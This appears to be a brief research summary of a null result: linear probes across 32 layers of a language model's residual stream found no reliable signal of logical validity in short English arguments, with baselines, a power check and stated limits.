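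Linear probes found no sign of logical validity in the model's residual stream while it read short English arguments with no question about them. The search used 4,000 arguments for training and 2,000 others for testing, each 30 to 150 tokens long and half of them valid. It covered 32 layers and three readings of the conclusion, with 96 probes in total. The best probe was right 52.7 percent of the time, against 50.4 percent for a predictor that uses only which words occur. When the team shuffled the labels and repeated the search, the best score exceeded 53.4 percent in only 5 percent of repeats. With 95 percent confidence, the best probe's true accuracy on arguments like these is below 54.5 percent. In 46 of 50 trials, the same search detected a planted signal that raised a probe's accuracy to 55 percent at one site. The result does not show that the model cannot recognise a valid argument,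 and it does not cover other single tokens in the conclusion, separate attention or MLP outputs, nonlinear probes, longer texts, other languages or prompts that ask whether an argument is valid.
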